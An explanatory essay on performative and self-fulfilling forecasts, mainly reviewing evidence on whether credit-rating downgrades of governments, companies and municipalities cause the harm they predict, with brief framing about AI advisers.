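# When Commercial Forecasters Change the Outcomes They Forecast: The Evidence and Its Lessons for AI Advisers

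## How can a forecast change its outcome, and how does a market choose forecasters?

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is unusually likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments strain the applicant's finances and make default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the estimate will look sound, even though the high rate helped cause the default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this simplified case as one example of a wide pattern in which predictions guide decisions that change what happens.

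Several professions sell forecasts that people act on in this way. Credit rating agencies publish graded opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay. Auditors, who check company accounts, can issue a going-concern opinion, a published warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Stock analysts estimate companies' future profits for investors. AI advisers, meaning AI systems whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions, now do some of the same work. Lenders, shareholders and suppliers respond to these judgements, and their responses can help or harm the company or government being judged. Whether changing outcomes helps forecasters earn a living is a separate question.

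### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it or acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if doing so makes that outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that traffic forecasts can defeat themselves. If a navigation service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Sometimes forecasters want their predictions to fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them.

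The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton used the term only for beliefs that start out false. He also explained why nobody corrects the mistake: "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start.

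Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gave a more exact definition. Someone acts on a belief, and the action makes the belief true; a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the sequence and think that the belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain fails that requirement, since drivers know that they do it only because everyone else does. Commercial forecasts can change outcomes without this misreading, since a lender may know that a higher rate strains the borrower and charge it anyway. The test for these forecasts is whether the outcome would have differed under another forecast.

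People usually meet evidence against a false or arbitrary belief before it has much effect, so Biggs looked for conditions under which such beliefs last. One condition is deference, as when a student accepts a teacher's verdict of being bad at mathematics and does not contest it. Another is that one mistake would do much more harm than the other. A depositor who leaves a sound bank loses little, but one who stays in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better evidence adds to the danger, so withdrawing can be rational even when the rumour of failure is probably false. Beliefs also persist where somebody profits from spreading them, as sellers of worthless remedies do. Rating agencies and auditors plausibly work under all of these conditions, since their readers defer to them, creditors have reason to act early, and they can earn fees.

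The belief must then have some way of producing the outcome. If depositors believe a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money, the bank can fail because no bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. In other cases, acting on the belief may change what the other side stands to gain or lose, or the other side may come to accept the judgement and behave accordingly. Biggs stresses that most mistaken beliefs do not bring about the outcome they predict.

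Merton's bank story should be read with caution. Reviewing the statistical work on American bank runs, Biggs found clear evidence that runs made sound banks suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened were financially indistinguishable from banks that escaped unharmed. Research on the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, found that the banks that failed had differed from the survivors before the panic. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the people in the queue, and their confidence could help a solvent bank survive a run.

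### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Two replies in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, showed that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a figure that comes true after people have reacted to it.

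A small example shows how. Suppose that a borrower's risk of default is 5% if nobody publishes a forecast, and 5% plus half the published figure if somebody does. A forecaster who works out the 5% in private and publishes it will be wrong, since the risk then rises to 7.5%. To be right, the forecaster needs a figure *p* that satisfies

*p* = 5% + *p*/2,

and the only solution is 10%. Publish 10%, and the risk becomes 10%. Such a figure is a fixed point: a forecast that proves correct once its own effect on the outcome is counted. It is exactly right, and it has doubled the risk.

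The same method works when a forecast defeats itself. Suppose the risk is 20% without a forecast, and a warning brings help that lowers the risk by half the published figure, in percentage points. A forecast of 20% would lower the risk to 10% and look like a false alarm, but a forecast of 13.3% would be correct because it would lower the risk to 13.3%. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argues that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version of this kind.

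Continuity is what guarantees that a fixed point exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it with a drawing. Put the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting risk on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. At a forecast of 0% the risk cannot be below zero, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At 100% the risk cannot exceed 100%, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve with no jumps has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast is correct. (It may do so more than once, in which case several different forecasts would each come true.)

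The guarantee no longer holds if the event's probability jumps as the forecast changes. Perdomo and colleagues imagine an event that is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen if the forecast is above it. A forecaster who says 0% sees the event happen and switches to 100%, then sees it not happen and switches back, and so on forever. Jumps are common because people act on thresholds. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

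Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round the problem by randomising the forecast. Suppose that the true risk is always one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and just over 50% will be one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half, so the errors cancel on average. Perdomo proved that forecasts correct in this averaged sense always exist, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcome stays within a bounded range. He also gave efficient methods for finding them.

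The weak point of the 1954 result was how the forecaster would find the correct figure. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the toy example, if people believe the forecast only half as strongly, so that the risk is 5% plus a quarter of the published figure, the correct forecast drops from 10% to about 6.7%. A forecaster who still publishes 10% will see a risk of 7.5%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, raised a deeper difficulty. In a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

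Perdomo's methods ease the knowledge problem because a forecaster need not know the response to its forecasts in advance. It can learn by publishing forecasts, observing the results and adjusting. But this requires many cases and a response that stays stable while the forecaster learns. A consumer lender with thousands of similar borrowers may have both. An agency that rates national governments has few defaults to learn from and cannot count on a stable response.

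### Accurate forecasts and best results

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 and distinguished two standards for a model. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have predicted better on the data that appear after its release. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own release would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other. Stability is much easier to check, because the developer needs only the data in hand, while checking optimality requires knowing what data every unreleased model would have produced.

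A standard way to score probability forecasts of loan default is to count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, square the difference between that number and the forecast, and average the results over many borrowers. A lower score is better.

| Published forecast | Default risk that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.13 |

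The 10% forecast is the stable one and the only one that matches its outcome. Yet a forecaster who wants the lowest error should publish 0%, even though it is false, because a low forecast keeps defaults rare and rare defaults add little to the squared error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a good score. Learning means predicting well under present conditions, and steering means moving conditions to where prediction is easier.

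Steering helps borrowers in this example, but it could also harm them. In Perdomo's one-point example, the coin-tossing forecaster near 50% is right on average but has about the worst squared error possible, 0.25. Publishing 0% produces a default risk of 1%, and publishing 100% produces a risk of 99%. Both forecasts have a squared error of 0.01, so they score equally well even though nearly every borrower repays under the first and nearly every borrower defaults under the second. The "best" forecast therefore depends on whose purpose it serves, and a borrower, a lender and a forecaster who wants a good score could each choose a different figure.

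A forecaster can reach the stable point without understanding the feedback. Suppose the agency in the first example publishes last year's default rate as its forecast. The forecast starts at 5%, then moves to 7.5%, 8.75% and 9.4%, closing half the remaining distance to 10% each year. Each revision brings the forecast closer to the outcome but also adds defaults. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. Under squared error, in an example as simple as this one, the response is weak enough if each extra point of forecast risk adds less than one point of actual risk.

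### How customers and employers choose forecasters

Forecasters can be accurate without doing any good, or the reverse, so it matters which ones stay in business. Market selection is the process by which some kinds of forecaster become more common as forecasters gain or lose business, jobs or users. Investors buy research that they find useful. Borrowers hire and pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and companies hire their own auditors. Investment firms promote some analysts and let others go. A user who dislikes one AI adviser's answers can switch to another in a minute.

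A market can reward forecasters for something they aren't aiming at. Biggs imagines several honest homeopaths whose remedies have no physical effect. The most enthusiastic ones persuade their patients that the remedies work, the patients feel better because they expect to, and these homeopaths prosper while their more cautious colleagues fail. Biggs offers this as a plausible explanation. Belief does relieve pain. Across experiments in which researchers told patients they were getting an effective painkiller, a dummy treatment reduced pain by 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. But it is an assumption that patients then move towards the more enthusiastic homeopaths.

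In explicit training of an AI system, a developer chooses a score and adjusts the model's parameters to improve it, which gives others a stated target to examine and dispute. Under market selection, nobody has to choose a target, and customers can favour a trait that no developer or employer set out to produce.

### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

The suspicion that forecasters gain business by changing outcomes contains three claims, and they are easy to run together.

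1. *Influence.* The forecast changes the outcome. A downgrade, for example, might raise a government's borrowing costs and bring default closer.
2. *Market reward.* The forecaster's business depends on what it forecasts. A company might dismiss an auditor who publishes a warning about it.
3. *The link.* The change in the outcome itself wins business. Borrowers might favour a generous agency because its ratings make their loans cheaper and so keep them solvent.

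A forecaster can influence outcomes without any market reward, as when a central bank's projections move an economy although the bank has no customers to lose. Astrologers can earn a good living from agreeable forecasts that change nothing. Even when influence and market reward occur together, that does not show that the market is responding to the influence. A rating agency's downgrades may hurt borrowers, and borrowers may leave it for a more lenient rival, but if they would have left just as quickly over a harmless downgrade, the harm did not contribute to the loss of business.

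A warning followed by a crisis is not evidence for any of the three. Suppose two agencies both publish a default risk of 10%. One covers borrowers whose risk is 10% whatever anyone publishes. The other covers borrowers from the example above, whose risk would have been 5% if the agency had published nothing. In both groups, ten borrowers in every hundred default, so the agencies' records are identical. Real agencies also direct their warnings at borrowers who are already in difficulty, so defaults would cluster after warnings even if nobody read the warnings. Nor does the crisis show why customers come or go, since those who move to the agency that gave the warning may be paying for foresight.

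The cleanest remedy is an experiment. Researchers have picked pupils at random, told teachers that these pupils had exceptional potential, and compared their later test results with those of their classmates. Biggs reports that, under the most favourable conditions, 63% of the chosen pupils scored above the median of the rest. No one can assign credit ratings to governments at random, so researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changes a forecast for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an agency changes its formula and some borrowers drop a grade although their finances have not changed. If they then pay more to borrow, or default more often, than similar borrowers whose grades stayed the same, the difference measures the effect of the rating. The comparison fails if the event is linked to the borrowers' outcomes in some other way, for instance if the agency changed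 the formula because it expected these borrowers to get into trouble.

Biggs treats the original Ponzi scheme as a related natural experiment in which hindsight shows that the belief had no basis. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from trading postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. The business produced nothing, so the early investors' profits can only have come from later investors' deposits. For some months the promise came true because people believed it. In July alone, about twenty thousand people invested.

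Testing the other two claims requires events that affect the forecaster's customers. To test for market reward, a researcher could follow the clients of an agency whose ratings shifted by accident and see who left. The link is harder to test because the forecast's effect must vary while its content stays the same. A law that stopped lenders from relying on ratings would come close to meeting this condition. If borrowers then lost interest in the generous agency, that would show they had been paying partly for its power over their borrowing costs.

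A natural experiment also measures the effect only where the event occurred, and effects can differ greatly between groups. In data from Michigan schools, teachers' expectations had a modest influence on mathematics results overall, but for African American students, moving from the lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise in grade from C to B+.

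## Do sovereign downgrades bring on the trouble they warn of?

A sovereign rating is a credit rating of a national government. The three large agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade governments on scales of about twenty steps, called notches, from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to default. Grades of BBB- (Baa3) and above are investment grade, and lower grades are speculative. A downgrade is in effect a forecast that default has become more likely. Governments often reply that the downgrade itself does the damage, because it scares lenders, which raises interest rates, worsens the public finances and leads to further downgrades. But a downgrade can do harm without starting such a spiral, and there is much better evidence for the harm than for the spiral.

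### How a downgrade reaches the economy

Ratings can raise a government's borrowing costs because lenders believe them. The yield on a bond is the annual return its buyers demand, and it rises as ratings fall, though not evenly. *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz, 1999) cites Moody's figures from 1994 in which yields rose only from 8% to 9% over the whole range from Aaa to Baa3, the lowest investment grade, then rose another point over the next two notches, to Ba2. The steep rise just below investment grade isn't explained by the fact that weak borrowers would pay more even if nobody read ratings.

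Regulation probably explains part of it. Some rules forbid institutional investors, such as pension funds, to hold speculative bonds, and others make them set aside extra capital against such bonds. When a government's rating falls to speculative grade, these investors may have to sell or stop buying, even if they think the agency is wrong. Private contracts can have the same effect. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) lists loans whose interest rate rises after a downgrade and bonds that the borrower must then buy back early.

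A sovereign downgrade also spreads to companies through the sovereign ceiling, the agencies' practice of seldom rating a company above the government of its home country. The practice makes some sense because banks in trouble often depend on their government for rescue. The agencies have loosened it since 1997, but it still limits ratings. *Bank Ratings and Lending Supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2014) cites a 2012 S&P count of only 113 private borrowers worldwide rated above their government. If S&P cuts a government from AAA to AA+, a company rated AAA will usually drop with it, however healthy its business, while a company rated A is already below the new ceiling and will often keep its rating.

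### The charge against the agencies in East Asia

The best-known case against the agencies comes from the East Asian financial crisis of 1997. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz argue that the agencies failed to warn of the crisis and then cut ratings too far. S&P did not downgrade Thailand until September 1997, well into the crisis. By December, Moody's had lowered Korea six notches, from A1 to Ba1, which is speculative grade. Five countries, including Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, fell from investment grade to speculative grade between 1996 and 1998, whereas none had during the Mexican crisis of 1994–95.

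Ferri and colleagues compared the rating cuts with the deterioration in each country's economic fundamentals and concluded that the agencies had cut further than the fundamentals justified. In their account, the excessive cuts raised the cost of borrowing abroad, drove foreign capital away and made the crisis worse, at least for some time. They also suggest that the agencies may have been severe to rebuild their reputations after failing to predict the crisis.

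The claim that harsh ratings deepened the crisis is the weak point in the argument. Yields on Indonesian, Malaysian and Thai bonds did rise after the downgrades, but Ferri and colleagues concede that a graph of this cannot easily establish cause. They rely on a finding by Helmut Reisen and Julia von Maltzan that rating changes during the crisis helped to predict later changes in yields. But rating changes would also help to predict yields if agencies and investors were responding to the same bad news and the agencies responded first.

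Two replies dispute the timing of the downgrades. Mora (2006), in *Sovereign credit ratings*, found that ratings had been sticky (slow to change) rather than procyclical (too generous in good times and too harsh in bad ones). According to Kaminsky and Schmukler, her 2001 version had accepted that ratings were procyclical but doubted that they had raised borrowing costs or cut off credit. *State Dependence and Stickiness of Sovereign Credit Ratings*, a later test on Moody's data from the Asian and European crises, also reports evidence of stickiness. El-Shagi (2010), in *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, examined the worst-hit countries case by case and found that in most of them, downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended. In some, the agencies were still cutting ratings after recovery had begun.

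This is strong evidence that the agencies did not start the crisis, but weaker evidence that they did not prolong it, since a country with a needlessly low rating at the end of a crisis may recover more slowly. El-Shagi also objects that the critics contradict themselves, because investors would have no reason to follow agencies that were so obviously wrong. The rules on institutional investors at least partly explain why they do. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds has to follow the rating whether or not its managers believe it.

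### The euro crisis

The dispute revived in October 2009, when a new Greek government announced that its predecessor had badly understated the budget deficit. Fitch downgraded Greece two days later and again in December. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, review the research that followed, which found evidence on both sides.

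On the critics' side, Rabah Arezki, Bertrand Candelon and Amadou Sy found that the December downgrade raised the price of insurance against default in several other European countries as well as in Greece. Baum and co-authors found that euro-crisis downgrades substantially affected where investors put their money. Manfred Gärtner, Björn Griesbach and Florian Jung tried to isolate the arbitrary part of ratings. They estimated the rating that each country's economic data would justify, subtracted it from the actual rating, and found that the unexplained part also moved yields. If so, a mistaken downgrade could raise a government's borrowing costs and so lead to another downgrade. But the unexplained part may reflect real information rather than a mistake, such as doubts about a government's willingness to cut spending, that agencies and investors both had and the statistical model left out.

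On the other side, Tjeerd de Vries and Jakob de Haan noticed that after the summer of 2012, yields in the weaker euro countries fell quickly while their ratings stayed very low, which should not have happened if low ratings had been holding yields up. They suggest that the central bank's unconventional policies may have broken the connection between ratings and yields, or that the agencies had become more cautious.

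Much of the evidence for strong effects comes from event studies, which measure how yields move in the days around an announcement. Those by Afonso and co-authors and by Kiff, Nowak and Schumacher, for example, look at roughly two weeks on either side. A jump over that period can matter a great deal to a bond trader but very little to a finance ministry. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz looked at a year on either side in 46 countries and found that, more often than not, yields peaked at about the time of the downgrade and then declined.

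### Companies at the ceiling

None of these studies can fully separate a downgrade from the bad news behind it. The sovereign ceiling offers a way to do so, because it makes agencies downgrade some companies for reasons that have little to do with the companies themselves.

Almeida and colleagues compared companies rated at or above their government's level just before a sovereign downgrade with similar companies rated below it, matching them on country, year, size, debt, cash flow and several other traits. Both groups face the same national crisis, but the sovereign ceiling lowers only the first group's ratings. The first group also has better credit, so it should suffer less if the crisis is the only cause of harm.

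In the year of the downgrade, the 73 companies at the ceiling cut investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, a fall of 8.9 percentage points, while the comparison companies cut theirs by 2.6 points. The simple difference between the two changes is 6.4 points. The study's main estimate, which corrects for remaining differences between the matched companies, is 8.9 points. The companies at the ceiling also borrowed less. Their yields rose by 0.34 points more than those of their lower-rated peers within three months and by 0.61 points more within six, according to Gillum (2017), a digest of the study, also titled *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*.

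Top-rated companies may simply be closer to the state and so more exposed to its troubles. The matching helps rule this out by covering government ownership and dependence on government spending. A more convincing check looks at periods when governments were in fiscal trouble but no agency downgraded them. Gillum reports that the two groups showed no discernible difference in investment, debt issuance or borrowing costs in those periods, so the gap appears only when the rating falls.

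Adelino and Ferreira applied the same method to banks. After a sovereign downgrade, the ratings of banks at the ceiling fell about 1.5 notches more than those of banks below it, and the number of loans they made fell by about 30% more. To rule out weaker demand for loans as the cause, the researchers looked only at borrowers in other countries and found a similar drop. They found no difference between the two groups in banking crises without a sovereign downgrade. The banks at the ceiling probably cut lending more because they lost more of their long-term and interbank funding.

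This is about the best causal evidence there is on sovereign ratings, but its scope is narrow. The method compares companies within a country, so it misses any effect that a downgrade has on all of them equally, and it cannot measure the effect on the government's own finances. The losses can't be added up to a national total, because competitors may have made some of the investment that companies at the ceiling gave up. The sample is also small, and most of the downgrades came in bad times, when companies that cannot borrow have trouble raising money in other ways.

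### A change of scale in American towns

In April and May 2010 Moody's came close to running an experiment by accident when it moved American states, cities and school districts onto the global scale it used for companies and countries. The global scale measured expected losses. For decades Moody's had graded municipal borrowers on a separate scale, which measured how likely they were to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government. The move raised ratings by up to three notches on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion, and Moody's stated that the change did not reflect any improvement in credit quality. Some borrowers' ratings already fitted the global scale and did not change, which provides a comparison group.

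In a draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015) first checked whether the upgraded places had become safer. Moody's ratings rose by about half a notch more in the upgraded group than in the other group. S&P, which had not changed its scale, rated many of the same bonds, and its ratings showed no significant difference between the two groups.

Over the three years after the upgrade, the upgraded places increased their bond issues by about 22% more than the others, and the yields they paid on new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more. In the year of the upgrade, local government employment grew by about 6% more and private employment by about 3% more. The private job gains were mostly in shops, restaurants, health and education, which depend on local customers or public money. Manufacturing, which sells elsewhere, did not gain. In the published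 version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90, at a cost of about $20,000 per job per year.

Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2018), in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, found that municipal rating upgrades increased incumbent politicians' vote shares and chances of re-election. Their explanation differs between versions of the paper. In another version they credit the extra spending that cheaper debt allowed, while in the 2018 draft they argue that the rating also influenced voters directly, beyond its effect on the local economy.

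The employment figures look large for an average rating difference of half a notch, and 2010 was an unusual year, with many local governments short of money and ready to spend whatever they could borrow. Still, it is hard to dispute that higher ratings on existing debt brought cheaper credit and then jobs. The study cannot show whether a downgrade would have the opposite effect, or whether the upgraded towns went on to default less often. Default rates matter for judging whether the ratings were self-fulfilling, because a rating predicts repayment and these results concern employment and income.

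### Growth after a downgrade

After a sovereign downgrade, a country's growth tends to be somewhat lower on average and much lower if the year goes badly. In *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, Kladakis and Skouralis (2025) studied 33 countries from 1990 to 2023. They estimated both average growth and the 5th percentile, the rate that growth would fall below only one time in twenty. Over the four quarters after a downgrade by Moody's, average growth was 1.11 percentage points lower than otherwise expected and the 5th percentile was 2.95 points lower, while the upper part of the range of possible growth rates hardly moved. The effect was largest after about six quarters and faded within about two years.

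These estimates control for current growth, credit, house prices and stock-market volatility. In a smaller sample of 28 countries, also controlling for public debt, the deficit, inflation and economic uncertainty lowered the 5th-percentile effect only from 2.77 points to 2.40. But agencies know things that no set of controls captures. The effect was more than twice as large (3.8 points against 1.6) when the agency had already lowered its published outlook in the same or the previous quarter. If the surprise of an announcement caused most of the damage, downgrades without that warning should have hurt more. The pattern would make sense if agencies gave warning in the cases that were already the worst.

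To deal with this problem, Kladakis and Skouralis use an instrument, a variable that helps predict rating changes but is otherwise unrelated to growth. They counted how often 42 large banks in 15 countries mentioned sovereign credit ratings in their annual reports, and used the previous year's counts to predict changes in Moody's ratings. They report that downgrades predicted this way still reduce growth.

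The counts predict rating changes reasonably well, but whether they meet the other requirement is doubtful. Kladakis and Skouralis argue that an annual report has no direct effect on the economy, which is surely true, but whatever made the bank write about sovereign ratings may well have one. A bank that keeps returning to the subject probably owns a lot of its government's bonds or fears a budget crisis, and either could lead it to lend less, with or without a downgrade. Using last year's reports does not help much, because fiscal crises last for years. All 15 countries had at least one downgrade, so they cannot be compared with troubled countries that escaped one, and it was that kind of comparison that made the study of companies at the ceiling persuasive. The instrument also tests only the average effect, so it provides no support for the figure of 2.95.

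The results also depend heavily on a few countries. When Kladakis and Skouralis left out the periods in which developed countries such as Greece and Portugal had speculative ratings, they were no longer statistically significant. The figures are best read as describing what tends to follow a downgrade, with some unknown part of it caused by the downgrade itself.

### The search for a spiral

Downgrades could push a country into default by themselves only if each downgrade raised yields and each rise in yields led to another downgrade. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz looked for such a spiral in monthly data from 46 countries between 1980 and 2014, which included 133 downgrades.

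They jointly estimated the yield that investors eventually settle on at each rating and the rating that agencies move towards at each yield. A country rated BB, for example, is on a downward path if the yield that goes with BB is high enough to make agencies cut again, but will tend to recover if that yield is low enough to favour an upgrade. A spiral requires some range of ratings in which yields are high enough to lead to further downgrades.

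They found no such range. The two relationships crossed only once, at a rating of AA- and a yield of about 2.5% after inflation, and below that point the pressure was upwards. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, they repeated the exercise on simulated data, and in 98% of the repetitions the pressure was upwards at every rating below A-. But recovery was extremely slow in their simulations, with a country that starts in default typically taking 26 years to regain investment grade and 81 to reach AA-.

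The effect of a downgrade on a country's bond yields depended on its starting rating. For countries with good or middling ratings, a two-notch downgrade had no significant effect. The effect became severe once the rating fell below about B+, which is well into speculative grade. A fall from B+ to B- raised yields by up to 3 percentage points and kept them higher for more than six years. The effect of a fall from B- to CCC peaked at more than 12 points and lasted for over a decade.

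Recent downgrades of highly rated countries fit this pattern. Moody's lowered the United States from Aaa to Aa1 on 16 May 2025, removing its last top rating. The yield on 30-year US government bonds briefly rose above 5% on the next trading day. Fitch cut France to A+ on 12 September 2025 and S&P did the same on 17 October, but French ten-year yields barely moved after either announcement. By then investors were already charging France about as much interest as Italy, which was rated several notches lower. They had evidently formed their own view of French politics without waiting for the agencies.

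El-Shagi and von Schweinitz also applied their model to two famous episodes. In August 1992 Moody's cut Italy by two notches, to AA-, a month before the country was forced out of the European exchange-rate system. Except in the first month, Italian yields then stayed within the range the model predicts after a cut of that size. For Greece they started the model in mid-2010, after the early downgrades. It tracked events until about the end of the year, when yields began to rise far beyond anything it could produce. They attribute the collapse to recession and political resistance to reform, and conclude that the early downgrades did not cause it.

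That conclusion is slightly too strong for Greece. The model describes how ratings and yields usually interact, so if Greece had been the one country in a true spiral, that would still have appeared in the model as an outside shock. The model also contains no other economic variables, so its rating shocks may include the effects of bad economic news, which would exaggerate the harm from downgrades at the bottom of the scale. The study is good evidence that downgrades don't normally cause spirals, but it can't rule out a rare one.

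### Harm without default

Real harm and the absence of a spiral are easy to reconcile once one looks at the size of the feedback. When each round is smaller than the last, as it was for the agency that published last year's default rate as its forecast, the feedback adds to the damage and then dies out. A 1-point rise in yields might grow to about 1.4 points through further rating cuts and stop there. (Some models allow for both a safe outcome and a disastrous one, with beliefs deciding between them; the next section takes these up.)

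Higher yields also take time to hurt most governments, because they apply only to new borrowing. If a government owes a full year's national income, refinances a seventh of its debt each year and sees its yields rise by 1 percentage point, its interest bill grows by only 0.14% of national income in the first year. Yields would have to stay high for several years to do serious damage, and after most downgrades they don't. Costs can rise much faster for a government rated near the bottom. If it owes 60% of national income, has to refinance a third of that every year and sees its yields rise by 10 percentage points, the extra cost is 2% of national income in the first year.

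Much of the harm from a sovereign downgrade falls on businesses and borrowers rather than the government. A company whose credit rating is capped at the government's can cancel a planned factory, and a bank in the same position can turn borrowers away, while the government keeps paying its debts without difficulty. This harm may reduce tax revenue enough to raise the risk of default slightly, but it does not make the agency's forecast come true.

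The fear of a self-fulfilling downgrade is therefore most reasonable for countries already close to default, where yields respond most and debts tend to fall due soonest. Even for these countries, El-Shagi and von Schweinitz found the danger limited. In a deliberately harsh test, they gave a country rated B two downgrades in consecutive months, and its chance of sliding into default was only 2%. They could not be as reassuring about countries with lower ratings, which account for very few of their observations.

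## Can a forecast be accurate and still have caused the failure?

Suppose a rating agency uses two grades, "safe" for borrowers with a default risk below 5% and "risky" for everyone else. One borrower can manage its debts at a low interest rate but struggles at a high one. If rated safe, it gets a low rate and has a 4% risk of default, but if rated risky, it gets a higher rate and the risk rises to 30%. Either rating would prove accurate, so both are fixed points, and an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other.

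If the agency rates a hundred such borrowers risky, about thirty will default, and about twenty-six of those would have survived with a safe rating. The agency's record contains no sign of this. The safe rating would have a better squared-error score (0.04 against 0.21, where lower is better), but only because rare defaults are easier to forecast.

### How two ratings can both be right

Manso (*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, 2011) worked out when a company can have more than one accurate rating. In his model, a company's cash flow rises and falls at random, and the interest on its debt depends on its credit rating. Many real debts work this way. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported rating triggers, contract terms that penalise the borrower after a downgrade. A company that keeps replacing short-term loans is in much the same position even without triggers, because new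 lenders look at its current rating.

The owners decide when to stop paying interest. In a bad year they may cover it with their own money, as long as they expect future profits to make up for it. Once cash flow falls far enough, they give up and the company defaults. Higher interest makes them give up sooner. The agency sets the cash flow a company needs for each grade so that the grade matches a stated range of default risk. If the owners will give up sooner, the agency has to require more cash flow for the same grade.

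These two responses reinforce each other. Stricter grading raises interest, which brings default closer, which justifies stricter grading. The process settles at an equilibrium, where the owners' decision is best for them given the ratings, and the ratings are accurate given that decision. The earlier guarantee of a fixed point required a response with no jumps, but Manso needs only that each side's response moves in the same direction as the other's. From this he proves that there is always a most lenient ("soft") equilibrium and a harshest ("tough") one, though they may be the same.

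His method for finding them also shows how they arise. He first supposes that the agency gives everybody its top grade. He works out when the owners would default, which ratings would then be accurate, when the owners would default under those ratings, and so on. Standards tighten at each step until they reach the soft equilibrium. When he starts from the lowest grade for everybody, standards loosen until they reach the tough one. If both searches end in the same place, only one rating policy is accurate. That always happens when interest is fixed. It also happens in one standard model of cash flow, in which shocks are permanent, even though interest depends on the rating. Feedback alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a company has two accurate ratings.

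In Manso's main numerical example, cash flow tends to return to a long-run average of 1. The company pays 0.75 a year in after-tax interest with a good rating and 1.3 with a bad one, so in a normal year it can cover its interest only if it has a good rating. Bankruptcy destroys 20% of the value of its assets. The present value of expected bankruptcy costs is about 10% of asset value under the tough agency and close to zero under the soft one. Manso chose these figures for illustration, and the penalty for a bad rating is severe, raising payments by more than 70%. The example shows that the choice between two accurate ratings can matter a great deal, but not how often real companies face that choice.

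### Falling off the cliff

When either rating would be accurate, a little bad news can also do a lot of damage. Suppose a mild recession adds two percentage points to the default risk of the borrower in the opening example, making it 6% if the agency rates the borrower safe and 32% if it rates the borrower risky. A safe rating requires a risk below 5%, so that rating would no longer be accurate. The agency has to rate the borrower risky, and the risk jumps from 4% to 32%. The recession accounts for two points of that rise and the downgrade for the other 26.

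The same thing can happen in the full model. A small change, such as a rise in general interest rates, can eliminate the soft equilibrium, leaving only the tough one. The company's rating then drops several notches at once, or the company defaults immediately, which the industry calls a credit cliff. To an outsider, the agency would seem to have missed the problem for years and then panicked, although its ratings were accurate throughout.

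The agencies have struggled with this circularity. In December 2001, days after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had several rating triggers, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It republished the report in 2004 with a correction accepting that triggers could count in its ratings. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would run stress tests to see whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that failing such a test is no reason for a downgrade, because even if the company would fail under harsh ratings, a lenient rating might still be accurate if the agency kept to it.

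### Competition for accuracy, and a small fee

In Manso's model, competition between rating agencies can make matters worse. He supposes that two agencies compete for market share, each trying to be more accurate than the other. When their ratings differ, the effect depends on which rating the loan contract uses.

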